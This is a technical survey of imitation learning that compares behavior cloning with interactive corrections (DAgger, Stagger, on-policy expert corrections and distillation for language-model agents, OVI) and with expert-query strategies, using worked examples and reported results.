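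On a wide, empty road, an expert might need two seconds to bring the car back after a bad steering command. At five commands a second and a reward of 1 per step, μ is at most about 10, however long the drive. On a narrow cliff road, the same command might send the car over the edge. If this happened at the start of the run, it would lose nearly H in reward, and the bound would become H²ε, which is no better than for cloning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Guide Your Learner* that tasks with serious risks often don't have a small μ.

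If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing, μ is the largest amount by which one wrong action can lower the expert's chance of success. A coding agent that deletes a backed-up file might lower that chance by one percentage point, making μ at least 0.01. If the file has no backup and the task depends on it, μ could be 1.

### When corrections offer no advantage

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers learners that memorize a separate action for each of |S| states at each of H steps. It shows that their worst-case shortfall is still of order |S|H²/N when they choose their own actions for N runs and can ask the expert about every state they visit. DAgger therefore can't improve on behavior cloning in the worst case.

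The proof relies on states that never came up in training. At each step, the learner has a chance of about |S|/N of being in such a state, where it has to guess. A wrong guess leads to a state with no reward and no exit, so the loss grows like εH², where the error rate ε is about |S|/N. Expert corrections don't help with the unseen states, because the learner could only ask about states it visited in training. They wouldn't help in the dead end either, because even the expert couldn't get out.

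In this example μ is close to H. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues call it pathological in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, because a driver can often recover from a local mistake. They prove that, for μ-recoverable tasks, a learner that can ask the expert achieves a shortfall of order μ|S|H/N. Any method that learns only from recordings has a worst-case shortfall of order |S|H²/N, even when μ is 1, which is larger by a factor of H/μ. With 50 states, 100 steps, a μ of 5 and a target shortfall of 1, ignoring constants, the learner needs 25,000 runs with expert answers or 500,000 recorded runs. Both numbers are very large for such a small task because neither learner can apply what it learns in one state to another.

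An accurate simulator can also reduce the amount of data needed. If the learner knows exactly how the task responds to each action, it can generate artificial runs through the states where it has already seen the expert's choice. This reduces the shortfall to order |S|H^(3/2)/N, so the same example needs 50,000 recorded runs. That is twice as many as when the learner can ask the expert questions, but the expert doesn't have to answer any.

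#### Counting whole runs

Under the earlier bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, policies that use the same parameters at every step need far fewer demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that interaction can't improve on that bound in general if labeling a whole run counts the same as demonstrating one.

Li and Zhang explain that the proof uses a task in which each run begins in one of many states and stays there for all H steps, whatever the agent does. An example is a machine that packs a different product each day and has to make the same choice for every box. If the learner has never seen that day's product, it may get all H boxes wrong. To keep the average shortfall below a target Δ, unfamiliar products must turn up in no more than about Δ/H of the runs, which takes on the order of H/Δ training runs. An expert who takes over gets the next box right, so μ is 1, but a demonstration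 and a fully labeled run are still equally useful because each reveals the right choice for one product.

Counting whole runs is also a problem in this example, because the expert answers the same question H times per run when one label would give as much information. Labeling one box is cheaper than demonstrating the whole day whenever the cost ratio C is less than H. But demonstrating only the first box would save even more, so the saving comes from avoiding repetition and has nothing to do with the learner's errors.

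*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a related construction. Each run begins in one of many starting states, and a hidden bit for each state determines which action leads to the good outcome. Whether the expert or the learner is acting, the learner can learn a state's bit only if a training run happens to begin there. Running the learner can reveal the consequences of its mistakes, but it can't make rare starting states more common.

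Li and Zhang prove that Tragger, a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs, has a shortfall of order R·log|Π|/n after n runs. This matches behavior cloning up to a constant factor, whether or not μ is small.

### Counting single labels

Stagger, Li and Zhang's main algorithm, asks the expert for only one label per run.

1. Run the current policy once.
2. Pick one of the H states in the run at random.
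3. Ask the expert for the right action in that state.
4. Update the policy before the next run.

With N labels there are N policies, and the finished agent picks one of them at random for each run. Li and Zhang assume that the expert is deterministic and is one of B candidate policies, where B is the number written |Π| above. They prove that the shortfall is then at most about

μH·log B/N.

The proof tracks how candidates are eliminated. All candidates start with equal weight, and at each step the learner draws one at random in proportion to its weight and acts on it. If the candidates are deterministic, one wrong answer eliminates a candidate. When candidates holding 10 percent of the remaining weight disagree with the expert's label, the learner had a 10 percent chance of erring in that state, and the label removes that 10 percent. A label therefore removes more weight in states where the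 learner was more likely to err.

Because the expert's policy is never eliminated, the total weight can't fall below 1/B of its starting value, so the chances of error in all N labeled states add up to at most log B. With a million candidates, log B is about 14, so the learner makes on average no more than 14 errors in the labeled states, however many there are. Since those states are drawn at random from the learner's own runs, its average error rate on those runs is at most about (log B)/N, plus a margin for sampling error. A run of H steps then contains at most about H·(log B)/N wrong actions on average, and each adds at most μ to the total loss.

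#### A worked comparison

Take a task of 1,000 steps with a total reward of up to 1,000, so H = R = 1,000. Let μ be 10 and log B be 20, which corresponds to almost 500 million candidates, and let the target shortfall be 10. Ignoring constants, Stagger needs

10 × 1,000 × 20/10 = 20,000 labels.

At that point the learner makes about one error per run, and each error costs up to 10. Behavior cloning, whose shortfall is of order R·log B/n, needs

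1,000 × 20/10 = 2,000 demonstrations,

or 2 million recorded pairs. About one run in 100 then contains a mistake, and the bound has to allow for the loss of all 1,000 points in each of those runs. Stagger uses a hundredth as many expert actions, so the costs are equal when a label costs 100 times as much as a recorded pair, at C = 100.

In general, with a target shortfall of Δ, Stagger costs C·μH·log B/Δ and cloning costs H·R·log B/Δ. The horizon, the number of candidates and the target all cancel, so Stagger is cheaper if

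C < R/μ.

Li and Zhang require C to be much smaller than R/μ, because the comparison ignores constants. It also compares two upper bounds, and cloning may do much better than its bound on an easy task. The table shows how the comparison depends on μ with everything else fixed.

| μ | Labels needed by Stagger | Recorded pairs needed by cloning | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2 million | 1,000 |
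| 10 | 20,000 | 2 million | 100 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 2 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 2 million | 1 |

In the ten-minute drives with takeovers, each label took 25 times as much effort as a demonstrated one early on and 100 times as much later. Corrections would be worth the effort at first and only break even later if μ were 10, and would never be worth it if μ were 100.

Li and Zhang observe that any method needs on the order of H/Δ single labels for tasks like the packing machine, where μ is 1, so Stagger is within a factor of about log B of the best possible. For other values of μ, the minimum number of labels is an open question.

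#### Runs that nobody pays for

The calculation ignores the time spent running the learner. Stagger needs a new run for each label, so 20,000 labels require 20,000 runs. At five decisions a second, that is about 1,100 hours of driving, compared with about 110 hours for the 2,000 demonstrations. This may not matter in a simulator. But if a person has to watch a real car throughout, the corrections take ten times as much human time as the demonstrations, not counting the time the expert spends labeling.

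Taking more labels from each run reduces the number of runs needed. Li and Zhang cite earlier experiments in which batches of states, such as 50 per run, gave comparable results. If 50 labels from one run were as informative as 50 from separate runs, the task above would take 400 runs, or about 22 hours. The packing machine example shows that this assumption can fail badly. The best number of labels per run therefore depends on how much the states in a run differ and how long each run takes.

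### Results on simulated robots

Li and Zhang compared Stagger with behavior cloning on four simulated robots: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. The experts were trained neural networks, each run had up to 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. On several tasks, Stagger used half as many labels as cloning and did at least as well. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, they suggest that Stagger could be worthwhile even if each label cost three times as much as a recorded state-action pair.

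A factor of two or three is far below the factor of 100 in the worked example. Cloning may do better on these robots than its worst-case bound suggests, as it did in Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment. The theory also assumes a choice among separate actions, whereas these robots take continuous commands.

Some of Stagger's advantage may also come from more varied data rather than from seeing the learner's own mistakes. Behavior cloning received its pairs in order along each recorded run, so its first 400 pairs could all come from the first 400 steps of one demonstration. Stagger's first 400 labels came from 400 different runs. Training behavior cloning on 400 states scattered across 400 demonstrations would help to separate the two effects.

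Tragger, which has the expert label whole runs, needed many more labels than Stagger on Ant and HalfCheetah, and often did worse than plain cloning. Its early policies soon got into useless positions, but the expert still had to label the rest of the run. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker because the simulator stops a run when the robot gets into a bad position, so the expert gives fewer useless labels.

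### Starting from demonstrations

Stagger has a milder form of the same difficulty, known as the cold-start problem. A policy that has learned almost nothing rarely reaches the situations where advice would be valuable, and ordinary demonstrations can get it past that stage with little expert effort. Warm-Stagger first removes every candidate that disagrees with a set of recorded demonstrations, then runs Stagger on the rest. Its bound is roughly the better of the bounds for the two kinds of data. The part that depends on the demonstrations can be up to H times worse than the bound for cloning, but Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor.

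Combining demonstrations with corrections can also work much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang give the example of a car that usually drives along the edge of a cliff and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. At the edge, any wrong action sends the car over, and the run is lost. On the slope, a wrong action takes it to a rest area, where it stays until it takes the one action that leads back to the road. The expert never makes a mistake, so it never enters the rest area.

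Behavior cloning sees demonstrations of driving along the edge but not of leaving the rest area, so to perform well it has to learn nearly all of the edge and avoid ending up in the rest area. Stagger could learn to leave the rest area from a single label, but its early policies keep going over the cliff. Warm-Stagger learns the edge from demonstrations and the exit from the expert's corrections. In the proof, three corrections are enough with probability at least one half. For a task with |S| states and episodes of length H, where a correction costs C times as much as a demonstrated step, Warm-Stagger's total cost is of order |S| + C, ignoring logarithms. Cloning can't reach the same order of performance at a cost of order H|S|, nor can Stagger at a cost of order HC|S|.

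Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 states at the edge, 1,000 on the slope and 100 steps per run. Cloning still did poorly after its demonstrations covered 80 percent of the slope. Warm-Stagger did far better than both alternatives when it started with 800 recorded pairs. When it started with only 200 pairs, it first had to learn more of the edge by falling off.

This example also shows that μ can be a poor guide to whether corrections are worth their cost. One correction in the rest area is extremely valuable, even though R/μ is close to 1, which suggests that corrections would help little. The ratio is that low because one wrong action at the edge can lose almost the whole reward, which puts μ close to H. But μ describes the worst state in the task, and the demonstrations have already dealt with that state. A developer deciding whether to pay for corrections would need to know how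 recoverable the remaining mistakes are.

On the four robots, Li and Zhang gave every method the same budget, equal to the cost of 400 recorded pairs for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker. Warm-Stagger spent an eighth, a quarter or half of that budget on demonstrations. When labels and recorded pairs cost the same, it did about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. When labels cost twice as much, it beat both alternatives with the right share of demonstrations. The experiments don't provide a rule for choosing that share in advance.

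### People correct in segments

These calculations assume the expert answers separate questions about single states. As Li and Zhang acknowledge, people often take over for a short stretch instead. Each label may then take less effort, but neighboring labels may give the learner nearly the same information. The learner also reaches only the first state of a takeover by itself, since the person's steering leads to the rest.

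A six-second takeover at five commands a second produces 30 labels. If all 30 were as useful as labels from separate runs, the 20,000 labels in the worked example would take 667 takeovers. If each takeover were only as useful as one such label, the example would take 20,000 takeovers. Li and Zhang leave a cost model for segments to future work, so we can't use their formula to tell where in this range the true number lies.

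## Why do corrections help in practice more than the basic theory predicts?

Foster and colleagues proved that, if labeling a whole run counts the same as demonstrating one, corrections have no general advantage over behavior cloning. Their proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and should match it, mistakes included. But people who train language-model agents keep finding that the agents learn more from corrected runs than from the same number of expert runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since corrections may still help on particular tasks, but the gain appears often enough to suggest that one of the assumptions usually fails.

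### How far software-repair agents drift

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix bugs in software. In each turn, the agent writes its reasoning and a command, to open a file or run a test, for example, and then sees the result. A repair can take up to 80 turns. Language-model researchers call the learner a student and the expert a teacher.

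The researchers first measured covariate shift. Two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had learned by behavior cloning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The students and Claude each produced 50 runs on ten randomly chosen problems. A separate model converted the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. For each turn, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to groups of ten such lists. They then calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's distribution and the expert's, which grows as their averages or spreads move further apart.

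The distance between the students' runs and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Ten examples can't determine the spread of a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, so the exact distances mean little. But the distance between two groups of the expert's runs has the same weakness, and it stayed very low. The measurement shows that the students reach histories the recordings don't contain, but not necessarily that they perform badly there, because an agent that fixes a bug in an unusual but correct way also moves away from the expert's runs.

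### Runs that the student starts and the expert finishes

Lauffer and colleagues call their remedy *on-policy expert corrections*. It works as follows.

1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on the problem until that turn.
3. Let the expert take over and finish the job. Software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, but nobody tells the expert that another model produced it.
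4. Run the program's tests and discard the run if any of them fails.
5. Discard the run if it contains the same command three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
6. Train the student to predict the expert's turns only. The student's own turns stay in the text as context.

If the student submits its work before the switch to the expert, the run is useless and is discarded. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

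This method produces a finished repair that the tests can check, whereas DAgger produces only labels. As in a human takeover, the student reaches only the first of the corrected states by itself. That matters less here because the state includes the whole history, so the student's early mistakes remain part of every later state. The method still lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee, and the student's recorded opening turns go out of date as it learns, unless someone collects new runs.

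The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had already been trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| About 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
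| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| The same, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

When corrected runs replaced half of the expert runs, with the total number nearly unchanged, the student solved 23 more tasks, a relative gain of 13 percent. The smaller student, whose expert was an open model with 32 billion parameters, gained 14 percent. Training on the mixture also worked better than training on 3,000 expert runs, although the mixture contained only 1,922 runs and, in half of them, the expert wrote only the later part.

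SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful measure of the strongest models' abilities, but that matters little here because the compared methods started from the same student and faced the same tasks. Chance is a bigger concern, since with 500 tasks it moves each score by about two percentage points. The comparison may also favor corrections because the student had already seen 2,000 expert runs, so another expert run offered less new information than the first corrected run.

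Training on the student's own successful runs, with no expert involved, barely helped the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. When the students trained on their own turns as well as the expert's corrections, the larger one lost nearly all the benefit of the corrections, while the smaller one did about the same as without those turns. Anyone who collects human takeovers faces the same choice about whether to train on the steps before the person stepped in.

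Runs that passed the tests weren't always good training data either. Some problems were so easy that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still solve them. Fewer than 4 percent of the larger student's runs were repetitive, but leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 percentage points. For the smaller student, 8.5 percent were repetitive, and leaving them in lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, from 17 to 11 percent, below its score before the training.

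Students seemed to learn slightly more from later switches. Those trained on switches at turns 0–6 solved 31.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 32.4 percent for turns 7–15 and 32.6 percent for turns 16–30. This fits the finding that drift grows over a run, but the largest difference is only eight tasks.

### On-policy distillation

When the expert is a language model, it can score every *token* (a word or part of a word) the student produces. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates a response, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each successive token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation to DAgger. *UOPD* (2026) describes the method as the dominant way to distill one model into another.

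A common measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gives token a the probability π(a) after some text, and the teacher gives it q(a), the divergence at that point is

Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/q(a)),

summed over all tokens. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then about 0.75, and it would be zero if they agreed.

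To save computation, many systems score only the token the student wrote. If it wrote the first token, the score is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes that token less likely. Song and Zheng point out that this doesn't identify a good replacement. The feedback is then much like a veto. Forward divergence, which swaps the roles of π and q, gives more weight to the tokens the teacher prefers. Training on a token drawn from the teacher reduces this divergence with little computation, and is close to training on an ordinary DAgger label.

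Distillation is harder for agents because a bad command changes what the student sees next, and teachers can give poor advice on histories they would rarely produce themselves. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore let the teacher sometimes replace the student's whole turn before it takes effect. The chance of replacement is s/(1 + s), where s is an estimate of how much the two models disagree in that turn, so the teacher steps in 20 percent of the time at s = 0.25 and 80 percent at s = 4. Their method did better than earlier distillation methods on every benchmark they tried.

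Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared several of these approaches on software repair. The student models had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. In their version of DAgger, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher gives an answer at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student learns from these answers. The scores are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they were able to run.

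| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

All three methods that used the student's own states beat training on complete teacher runs, though plain distillation did so by only half a percentage point for the smaller student. Like Stagger, distillation had the cold-start problem. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13 percent of a 100-task subset with distillation and 20 percent with turn-by-turn mixing.

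The researchers also measured the reverse divergence between the smaller student and its teacher on the student's own runs. Training on complete teacher runs reduced it from about 0.27 to 0.10, but more demonstrations then raised it to 0.126, making the student less like its teacher in the situations it reached by itself. With turn-by-turn mixing, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

The same pattern appears outside software repair. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write test programs for computer chips, using a simulator to score how much of a chip design each program exercised. With the same number of simulator runs and the same amount of training data, the student learned more when the teacher revised the student's drafts than when the teacher revised its own. Revising the student's worst drafts worked better than revising its best. When the student had nearly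 caught up with the teacher, the researchers had it revise its own drafts and kept the revisions that scored well in the simulator. The 4-billion-parameter student ended up passing 69.2 percent of the test problems, compared with 63.9 percent for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. This last gain depended on the simulator, which could identify good revisions without the teacher.

### When the expert makes mistakes

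Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer one explanation for such results: the learner should match an expert who makes no mistakes, but it can only observe one who does. At each step, their expert follows the good policy π\* with probability 1 − η. With probability η, it acts according to a noise distribution ν instead. The observed policy is therefore

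(1 − η)π\* + ην.

A learner that copied this policy perfectly would meet Foster and colleagues' standard for success, but it would also copy the mistakes.

Mistakes do more damage in a demonstration than in a label. If an expert has a 5 percent chance of erring at each step of a 100-step task, only 0.6 percent of demonstrations (0.95¹⁰⁰) contain no mistake. If a run never returns to the right path after a mistake, only those demonstrations show what to do at step 100 of a run that has gone well. A learner that avoids the expert's mistakes reaches that point in every run, so it needs to know what to do there.

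When the learner acts and the expert only labels, a mistake by the expert produces only one wrong label. The next state depends on the learner's action, so the expert has another chance to give the right label there. Over many runs, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, and training can separate the two.

#### How many demonstrations it takes

With a perfect deterministic expert and |Π| candidate policies, cloning needs on the order of R·log|Π|/Δ demonstrations to reach a shortfall of Δ, where R is the range of the total reward. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, with a noisy expert, this number grows by a factor of at most about

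(1 − η)^(−(H + 2)),

even if the learner knows η and ν exactly. The factor is roughly e raised to the number of mistakes per run. One mistake per run, on average, multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 3, while ten mistakes multiply it by more than 20,000.

With a million candidates and a target shortfall of 1 percent of R, a perfect expert has to provide about 1,400 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If the expert errs 5 percent of the time, the bound rises by a factor of 187 for a task of 100 steps, to about 260,000 demonstrations, and by a factor of about 31,600 for a task of 200 steps, to about 44 million.

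Those figures are upper bounds. Sriraman and colleagues also construct tasks where the exponential growth does occur, and show that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it. Their lower bound has an extra factor of η, so for short tasks the worst case could be about one-twentieth of these figures.

If the learner can ask the expert about its own states, and the right action is always the same in a given state, the number of labeled runs doesn't depend on H at all. It is of order

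R·log|Π| / (Δ·(1 − η(1 + ρ))²),

where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. With ρ = 0.1, the example takes about 1,600 labeled runs at either length. The learner doesn't need to know η or ν, but it needs an upper limit on η, which takes the place of η in the formula, and η(1 + ρ) must be less than 1. This means that the expert must give the right answer more often than the noise gives any particular wrong one.

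If the right policy involves chance, the guarantee is weaker. The number of labeled runs grows with H², provided the learner knows the noise. That is far slower than exponential growth, but for a task of 100 steps with the same noise and a million candidates, it could still take over a billion labeled runs to bring the learner's distribution over runs within 0.01 of the expert's in squared Hellinger distance. The corresponding bound for recordings is smaller at that length and becomes larger only on longer tasks. So the theorem shows that corrections need less data than recordings once tasks are long enough, but it doesn't show this for short tasks.

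#### Tests on arithmetic

Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (where counting restarts at 0 after 6), writing down the running total after each number. At each step, their noisy expert had a 20 percent chance of writing a random digit. After its first wrong total, it wrote only random digits. About 0.3 percent of its recorded solutions were correct at every step.

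With a perfect expert, behavior cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. With the noisy expert, it learned nothing useful from over a million solutions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, but a variant called NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that standard distillation samples each token from the student's probabilities, while NAIL always takes the most likely one. A sampled token can give a wrong total, and after that the teacher's answers in this experiment are useless. Querying the teacher on the student's own states therefore worked only when the student also avoided needless errors during the process.

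This expert was about as unhelpful as possible because it never recovered from a mistake. In some tests with shorter sums or less noise, behavior cloning did better with a slightly noisy expert than with a perfect one. Noise injection also improves behavior cloning in robotics.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The student, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, started at 9 percent accuracy. Its teacher, with 1 billion parameters, scored 60 percent under normal settings. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its accuracy fell to zero and its answers often ended in random characters. Cloning and standard distillation then failed completely, but NAIL with the reverse divergence still improved the student. The paper's main text calls this the only method that worked, though its appendix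 also reports gains for the forward version.

A student can learn from a teacher even if the teacher never solves a problem. This is possible because a higher temperature makes the teacher's probabilities more even without changing their order, so the best token at any given point is still the most likely. The teacher fails because it has to choose hundreds of tokens in a row, and its early mistakes ruin the rest.

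Noise probably explains only part of the gain in the software-repair experiments. Lauffer and colleagues discarded failed runs from both the expert's demonstrations and the corrected runs, which removed the mistakes that mattered most. A successful demonstration can still contain a pointless search or a bad command that the expert later undid, but such noise is much milder than in the arithmetic tests.

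### When the learner cannot copy the expert

With the teacher at its normal temperature, every method that used the student's own states also beat behavior cloning on GSM-8K. This may be because the student has about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, so it probably can't reproduce the teacher's policy and realizability fails.

A learner that can't copy everything the expert does may still perform as well as the expert. For example, a driver on an empty motorway may change lanes according to habit, mood and the view. Predicting these choices would take a large model, but they don't affect the journey. A smaller model might learn that both lanes are equally good and that it should avoid the ditch.

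Viano, Moulin and colleagues develop this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* They assume that the learner has a set of candidate value functions, one of which is Qᴱ, the expected reward if the expert takes over after a given action. The learner doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy, and it observes only the expert's actions, never rewards.

Their algorithm, OVI, relies on the handover argument behind recoverability. By that argument, the total shortfall is exactly the sum over all steps of

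Qᴱ(s, expert's action) − Qᴱ(s, learner's action),

averaged over the states the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know which candidate is Qᴱ, so it looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert according to every candidate. Such a policy must also do well according to the true one. OVI finds it one step of the task at a time.

1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h and ask the expert for the right action there. Repeat this many times.
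2. Find the candidate value function by which the expert's answers look most superior to the learner's current choices.
3. Make the actions that this candidate rates highly more likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same answers, average the resulting policies, and move on to step h + 1.

Viano and colleagues prove that the number of expert answers needed is at most of order

H⁵·R⁴·log A·log|Q| / Δ⁴,

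leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. A is the number of available actions and |Q| the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear, so the expert's habits can be as complicated as they like. But the bound is far too large to serve as a budget. For a task of only ten steps and a shortfall of 10 percent of R, it comes to a billion answers, even before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reduces the main factor to H³R²/Δ², or 100,000 in this example, but the bound on the number of runs by the learner remains much larger.

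#### Why recordings are not enough

A robot comes to a fork where both paths lead to the same goal. The expert always goes left, but Qᴱ is equal for the two directions because the expert would succeed either way, so a robot that chooses by value goes right half the time. On the right-hand path, it has to press one of two buttons. Its two candidate value functions rank the buttons differently, and no recording shows the expert there. If the robot guesses, it fails in a quarter of all runs, and more recordings of the expert going left won't help. Asking the expert once on the right-hand path would show the robot which button to press.

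Viano and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a task with three states and two steps. Any method that derives its policy from the candidate values in the usual ways loses at least a quarter of the available reward, however many demonstrations it has. Behavior cloning would copy the expert and go left, but it must be able to represent the expert's policy.

There is also a proven limit for all methods that use only recordings. For some two-step tasks with two candidate value functions, they need on the order of X/Δ demonstrations, where the number of states is proportional to X and Δ is the target shortfall. With X = 10,000 and Δ = 0.01, that is about a million demonstrations. A learner that has only recordings can't take advantage of having just two value functions to choose between.

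#### Shrinking the network

To test the theory, Viano and colleagues used four standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units each. Methods that learned from recordings received ten expert runs, while interactive methods received ten rounds of expert labels on the learner's own runs. Each result was an average over 50 repetitions.

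With full-size networks, behavior cloning and DAgger did well on all four problems. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two units per layer. An earlier method that learns values from recordings alone generally deteriorated faster than OVI. In a separate artificial task, OVI matched the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger did, but its runs never came to resemble the expert's. That task had a very large number of equally good policies, and DAgger had to learn which one the expert was using.

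DAgger's decline shows that asking the expert about the learner's own states wasn't enough to overcome the size problem. The learner also had to use the answers to estimate values. The students trained by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues only imitated the expert's text, so the theory behind OVI doesn't directly explain their gains. Nobody has yet shown that OVI works for training language models.

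The choice of divergence may give distillation some of the same benefit. When a student can't match its teacher exactly, the forward divergence pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, which can lead it to produce blends that the teacher never would. The reverse divergence mainly penalizes text that the teacher is unlikely to write, so the student can settle on one good way of answering. But in the GSM-8K test with the teacher at normal temperature, the forward versions did somewhat better, at about 40 percent accuracy, so the advantage of the reverse divergence is far from certain.

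### When the expert is a person

People make slips too, so the argument about noisy experts partly applies to them. It fits occasional errors, such as a driver's hand slipping, better than consistent ones, such as a driver always cutting corners. When the error is consistent, asking again produces the same wrong answer, and the learner cannot tell that it is wrong. The theory also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in the states the learner reaches and the states the expert reaches.

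Learning from human demonstrations should rarely go as badly as it did in the arithmetic test, because people often notice a slip and correct it, which gives the learner an example of recovery. The danger is greater when an early mistake, such as a wrong assumption in a program, can go unnoticed and affect everything that follows.

Labels protect the learner from the expert's slips because they don't change the run. In a takeover, the expert's actions do take effect, so a slip can spoil the remaining steps, as it would in a demonstration. The theory therefore supports labeling by fallible people more strongly than it supports takeovers, even though people find takeovers easier.

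In principle, OVI would also work with a person, since it needs the person to provide only actions, not probabilities or values. It could save a learner from copying the person's habits, but it couldn't make up for information the learner lacks. For example, a car that can't detect a siren has no way to judge the value of braking for it.

On-policy distillation in its usual form doesn't work with human experts, because no person can state the probability of every token in a long response. Li and colleagues' version of DAgger needs only the expert's written answer at each turn, but a repair of 80 turns would require 80 answers. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could supply the second half of their mixed runs. For each correction, someone would then have to read up to 30 turns of an agent's work, understand what it had already changed, and finish the repair.

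## Who should decide when the expert is asked, and how much labor does that save?

Once an agent is right most of the time, labeling every state it reaches wastes most of the expert's effort. In simulated tasks, letting the agent decide when to ask has cut the number of labels by 14 to 97 percent. But this reduces human time by the same proportion only if nobody has to watch the agent between requests.

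DAgger requires the expert to label every state the agent visits, which is a lot of work from the start. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active Imitation Learning* that the first round, which uses ordinary demonstrations, already takes about as much expert effort as behavior cloning, and each later round adds more. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that constant labeling soon exhausts a human driver, which limits the number of rounds.

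To reduce the expert's labor, either a program has to decide when the agent asks for help, or an overseer has to decide when to take over.

### Four ways to trigger a query

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, predicts the agent's error to decide when the expert should drive. One network turns a camera image into a steering angle. A second network uses the same image to predict whether the squared difference between that angle and the expert's would exceed a threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only the states in which this happens are added to the training data. Both networks then train again. Zhang and Cho expected this prediction to be easier than steering, since it might be enough to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger and crashed less. However, the second network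 also needs expert-labeled states for its training.

EnsembleDAgger instead trains several copies of the policy and asks the expert when their proposed actions differ too much. If five copies propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.4; if they propose −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, it is 80. The copies are expected to agree where they have seen plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) argues that copies may also disagree because several actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The agent may then keep asking about situations it has mastered.

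ThriftyDAgger uses this kind of disagreement as a sign of novelty and combines it with another network's estimate of risk. The designer sets a target for the share of states in which to ask the expert, and the program sets its thresholds to match. This makes the labor easier to budget, but the right share is hard to know in advance and changes as the agent improves.

CRSAIL, which Firouzkouhi and colleagues introduced in December 2025, ignores the agent's actions and asks only whether a state is unfamiliar.

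1. Train a first policy on demonstrations and run it several times without asking for labels.
2. For each state it reaches, measure the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labeled.
3. Choose a threshold R so that a share α of these distances lies above it.
4. After each later run, ask for the expert's action in every state whose distance exceeds R, add the answers to the data and retrain.

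With 999 distances and α = 0.93, R is the 70th smallest, so at first the expert labels about 93 percent of the states. As the new labels fill gaps in the data, the query rate falls. Setting a threshold from the ranks of earlier scores is a form of *conformal prediction*. It would guarantee that the share of queries is at most about α if later states were drawn independently from the same source as the first ones. But the policy changes during training and neighboring states resemble each other, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat the guarantee as an ideal. They also calculate R only once, because resetting it for each new policy would keep the query rate from falling.

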